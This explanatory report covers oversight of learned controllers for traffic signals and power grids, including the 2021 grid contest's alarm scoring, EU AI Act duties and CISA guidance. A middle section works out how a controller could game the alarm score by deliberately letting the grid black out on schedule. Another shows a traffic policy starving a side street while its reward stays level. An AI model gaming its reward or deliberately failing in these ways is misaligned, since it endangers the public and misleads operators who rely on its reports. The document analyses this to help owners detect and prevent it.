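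A temporary plan with 25 seconds of side-street green would serve 500 cars an hour and clear the queue in about 14 minutes, with some added delay on the main road. Control engineers call a smooth handover "bumpless transfer", which for a junction means preparing this recovery plan in advance.

Returning a grid to its normal arrangement can take longer than an emergency allows. If a controller in the contest simulator has rearranged eight substations, restoring them one per step takes about 40 minutes, while an overloaded line may disconnect after 15. The second-placed controller in the 2021 contest once made a long run of switching actions that took the grid far from its normal arrangement. The sequence seemed aimless to Marot and colleagues. Engineers could cap the number of substations that differ from the normal arrangement, so that an operator can always restore it in time.

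### A contest for controllers that call for help

A controller could also warn the operator before it fails. The 2021 contest, which had 100 participants, tested this on a simulated grid that lost a line about once a day. The total score over 24 week-long scenarios was 30% alarm score and 70% operating score.

Each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget", which represented the operator's limited patience. The budget refilled at 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of 3, so each unit took 16 hours to replace. An alarm also had to specify one of three areas of the grid.

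A scenario without a blackout earned 100 alarm points. A blackout without a valid alarm earned −200. If the controller raised a valid alarm d minutes before a blackout, the published results fit

score = 100 × (1 − ((35 − d)/25)²) × F,

where F is 1 for the right area and two-thirds for the wrong one. (The formula printed in the paper has no square, but the individual scores match only with one.) An alarm 35 minutes ahead in the right area earned 100, and one 20 minutes ahead earned 64. Alarms in the last 10 minutes, or more than an hour ahead, didn't count.

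| | Winner | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with less than one alarm left | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |

At these rates, the winner raised roughly 80 alarms over the test and correctly warned of five blackouts. Some of the other alarms may have flagged real dangers that the controller then avoided, but an operator would have had to investigate all of them. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine valid alarms from the two controllers earned full marks for the area it named.

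In six of the seven blackouts without a valid alarm, an alarm came only 10 minutes ahead, too late to count. Marot and colleagues report that these failures often followed the loss of a high-voltage line. A rule that triggers an alarm only after an overload can't give more than those 10 minutes' notice. They therefore tested a rule that also simulates line losses in advance. Combined with a controller that searches for good actions in simulation, it gave valid alarms in 13 of 24 month-long scenarios, up from 10 with the simpler rule.

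No human operator took part in the contest, and the alarms had no effect on the grid. The results show how well the controllers predicted their own failures, but not whether a person could have prevented them.

### Gaming the alarm score

If a controller announces a blackout 35 minutes ahead and names the right area, it earns as many alarm points as if no blackout had occurred. This can make it worthwhile for the controller to let the grid fail at the announced time.

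Suppose a controller has just raised its last alarm. It can try to save the grid, with probability p of finishing the scenario, or let the grid fail in 35 minutes. If the rescue fails, the blackout comes too late for the alarm to count. Suppose finishing earns 80 operating points and a blackout earns 0, no matter when it happens.

- On the alarm score, letting the grid fail earns 100, while the rescue attempt earns 100p − 200(1 − p) on average. With the 30% weight, deliberate failure gains 90(1 − p).
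- On the operating score, deliberate failure gives up 80p. With the 70% weight, it loses 56p.

Deliberate failure therefore scores higher whenever p is below 90/146, or about 62%. Most operators would want the controller to try even when p is much lower. If an unannounced blackout earned 0 alarm points and a perfectly announced one earned 50, the threshold would fall to 17%, but the incentive to raise alarms would also be weaker.

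A less drastic trick is to raise an alarm after every line loss. The simulator disconnected about one line a day and the budget allowed 1.5 alarms a day, so a controller could usually do this without judging the danger.

The share of blackouts a controller announces is also a poor measure by itself, because failures are easier to predict when nobody tries to prevent them. With the improved alarm rule, a controller that never acted announced 21 of its 24 failures, compared with 13 for the one that searched for good actions.

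Marot and colleagues looked for deliberate blackouts by the two best controllers and found none. But the winner used a fixed rule, also described by van der Sar and colleagues, that raised an alarm when the controller could not resolve an overload, so training had given it no reason to time its blackouts. Marot and colleagues suggest learned alarms as the next step, but a single policy trained on the whole score would have a reason to time its blackouts.

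### Why few overrides can mean two different things

People tend to trust automated advice too readily, a tendency called automation bias. Measured rates for grid, rail or traffic control rooms are hard to find. CISA warns about over-reliance but gives no rate, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal side. Marot and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found learned agents frustrating teammates, but it used a card game, and the result concerns frustration more than over-reliance.

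Staying alert is difficult when errors are rare. Suppose a tool gives advice every five minutes and is wrong once in 500 times. An operator who approves everything without looking is right 99.8% of the time. At 96 recommendations per eight-hour shift, a wrong one appears about once every five shifts.

The number of overrides can't tell the owner whether this is happening. Compare two control rooms that each handle 1,000 recommendations:

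| | Good policy, alert operator | Poor policy, inattentive operator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 2 | 20 |
| Share the operator catches | 100% | 10% |
| Overrides | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong actions carried out | 0 | 18 |

An independent engineer could review a random sample of 200 accepted recommendations. In the second control room, the engineer would have a 98% chance of finding at least one wrong action, assuming they recognised any that were in the sample.

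The owner can also test operators directly by planting bad recommendations during simulator training. This needs many trials, because if an operator catches 14 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. Operators may be more alert in a training session than on an ordinary night shift, so the measured rate is probably too high.

Overrides can be mistaken too. Staff who distrust a tool may reject good advice or ignore the tool, as staff at Swissgrid did at first. A useful log records the reason for each override and what happened afterwards.

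### What to monitor

CISA recommends keeping timestamped logs of the inputs and outputs of AI components, and making the AI's actions distinguishable from those of people and other machines. It also recommends setting thresholds at which the system returns to non-AI control. For a learned controller that might be gaming its reward, the owner also needs measurements that aren't part of the reward.

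| Check | How often | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unrewarded measures, such as waits on side streets and at crossings | Weekly, for each approach | A steady rise while the reward stays level |
| Overrides and guard interventions | Daily, by hour and place | A sudden change in either direction |
| Inputs compared with the training data | Daily | More readings outside the training range |
| Complaints | Monthly, by place | A cluster at one junction |
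| Old controller back in charge | For a few weeks each year, on alternate days | Better results on an unrewarded measure |

Measures that are not part of the reward should come from separate equipment where possible. In an interview with Katie Searles for the magazine *CiTTi*, David Watts, a signals engineer at Transport for Greater Manchester, mentioned journey times from Bluetooth devices and number-plate cameras. He also hoped that learned control would not need the long-term validation that conventional systems often require, because it should detect changes in traffic by itself. That may save some retuning, but the controller still adapts to maximize its written reward, so the owner has to keep checking whether that reward serves road users.

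Guard and override counts need a breakdown by hour and place because totals that include quiet nights can hide frequent corrections at the peak, as on I-24. A fall in guard interventions can also mean that the guard has stopped working.

Complaints can reveal harms that no sensor measures, but they are easy to misread. If a junction averages two complaints a month, it will get six or more by chance in about 1.7% of months. In a city with 200 such junctions, about three will get that many in a typical month. When complaints rise, operators should check the other measures before changing the controller.

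Switching back to the old controller helps show whether the learned one caused a drift in the inputs. It also keeps the old system working and gives staff practice running it. A detector that compares the policy's actions with those of a trusted policy could provide another alarm, though this method was unreliable in the merging experiments.

### How long detection takes

Suppose a controller retrains every night and is rewarded only for low delay on the main road. It learns to keep shortening the side street's green light, which adds about a second a week to the average wait there. The wait is normally 40 seconds, and its Monday-to-Friday average varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 seconds.

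The city uses two alarms. One goes off if the side-street wait exceeds 49 seconds in any week. The other keeps a running total. Each week it adds the amount by which the wait exceeds 41.5 seconds, or subtracts the shortfall, but the total cannot drop below zero. It goes off when the total passes 15.

| Week | Main-road delay, rewarded (s) | Side-street wait, unrewarded (s) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
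| 1 | 12.1 | 42 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 45 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 43 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 46 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 12.0 | 44 | 12.0 |
| 7 | 11.9 | 49 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 12.1 | 47 | 25.0 |
| 9 | 12.0 | 48 | 31.5 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 52 | 42.0 |

The problem does not show up in the reward. The running total triggers an alarm in week 7, and the single-week limit triggers one in week 10. If the weekly variation is random and roughly bell-shaped, either alarm would go off by mistake less than once in ten years. A city that surveyed the street only every three months might not notice the problem until week 13.

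The alarm doesn't reveal the cause, because the side street may have become busier. To find the cause, the engineers freeze the policy and alternate it with the old plan. If the policy makes drivers wait 7 seconds longer, they need about 12 weekdays under each controller for an 80% chance of detecting a statistically clear difference. That takes another five weeks, so they can explain the problem about 12 weeks after it began. If the harm is severe, they should restore the old plan before investigating.

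### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delayed them until 2 December 2027. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

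The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or service efficiency doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A speed-limit system meant to prevent crashes would probably qualify because of its purpose. A signal controller sold to reduce delays is harder to classify. Its vendor could argue that street equipment prevents conflicting green lights whatever the policy outputs, so a failure would only make people late. The European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines suggest otherwise. They treat AI that adjusts traffic lights as having a direct impact on road safety, and for a similar system they list gridlock and blocked ambulances among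 the dangers.

For electricity, the draft treats demand forecasts and outage warnings as lacking a direct safety function. A policy that switches lines itself could cause a blackout, so the case for exempting it is weaker. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, the guidelines aren't binding, and human involvement doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk group. The draft also predates the new definition.

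Article 14 of the Act requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The stop function must halt the system "in a safe state", which for a junction or a grid has to mean a working fallback. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy, so the article allows a person to supervise a signal controller without approving each green light. It sets no minimum for how often an overseer must catch a bad decision. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the provider and the organisation that uses the system.

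Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to describe what the system is designed to optimise for. The Act also defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A controller that earns an excellent reward while neglecting a side street could therefore perform badly in the legal sense. But the provider states the intended purpose, so if it writes "reduce delay on the main road", the neglect doesn't count against the system's performance.

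Providers will have to collect and review experience from the use of their systems, and the Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for their monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A 23-minute wait for drivers on a side street is unlikely to meet that definition, so a city can't rely on incident reports to detect specification gaming.

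Models of a system already on the market before the duties apply get a grace period, which ends if the design changes significantly. The amendment's explanation of this rule doesn't mention retraining or a new reward, so a city that changes the reward should ask its lawyers whether that counts as a significant design change.

### What US guidance covers

The CISA document gives owners non-binding advice to consider first whether an established, simpler technology would do the job. They should then test the AI away from the live system, monitor it for drift, plan how to bypass it and keep a fallback to conventional or manual control. The document's list of AI risks includes poor data, drift, false alarms and over-reliance, but not a controller that scores well on the wrong objective. It recommends performance indicators but does not require any of them to come from outside the reward.

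An owner can cover part of this in the contract. CISA recommends that vendors disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The contract could state that this disclosure includes gaming found at other sites. It could also require the vendor to hand over the reward formula, report every change to it, and supply the data needed to check it against independent measurements.
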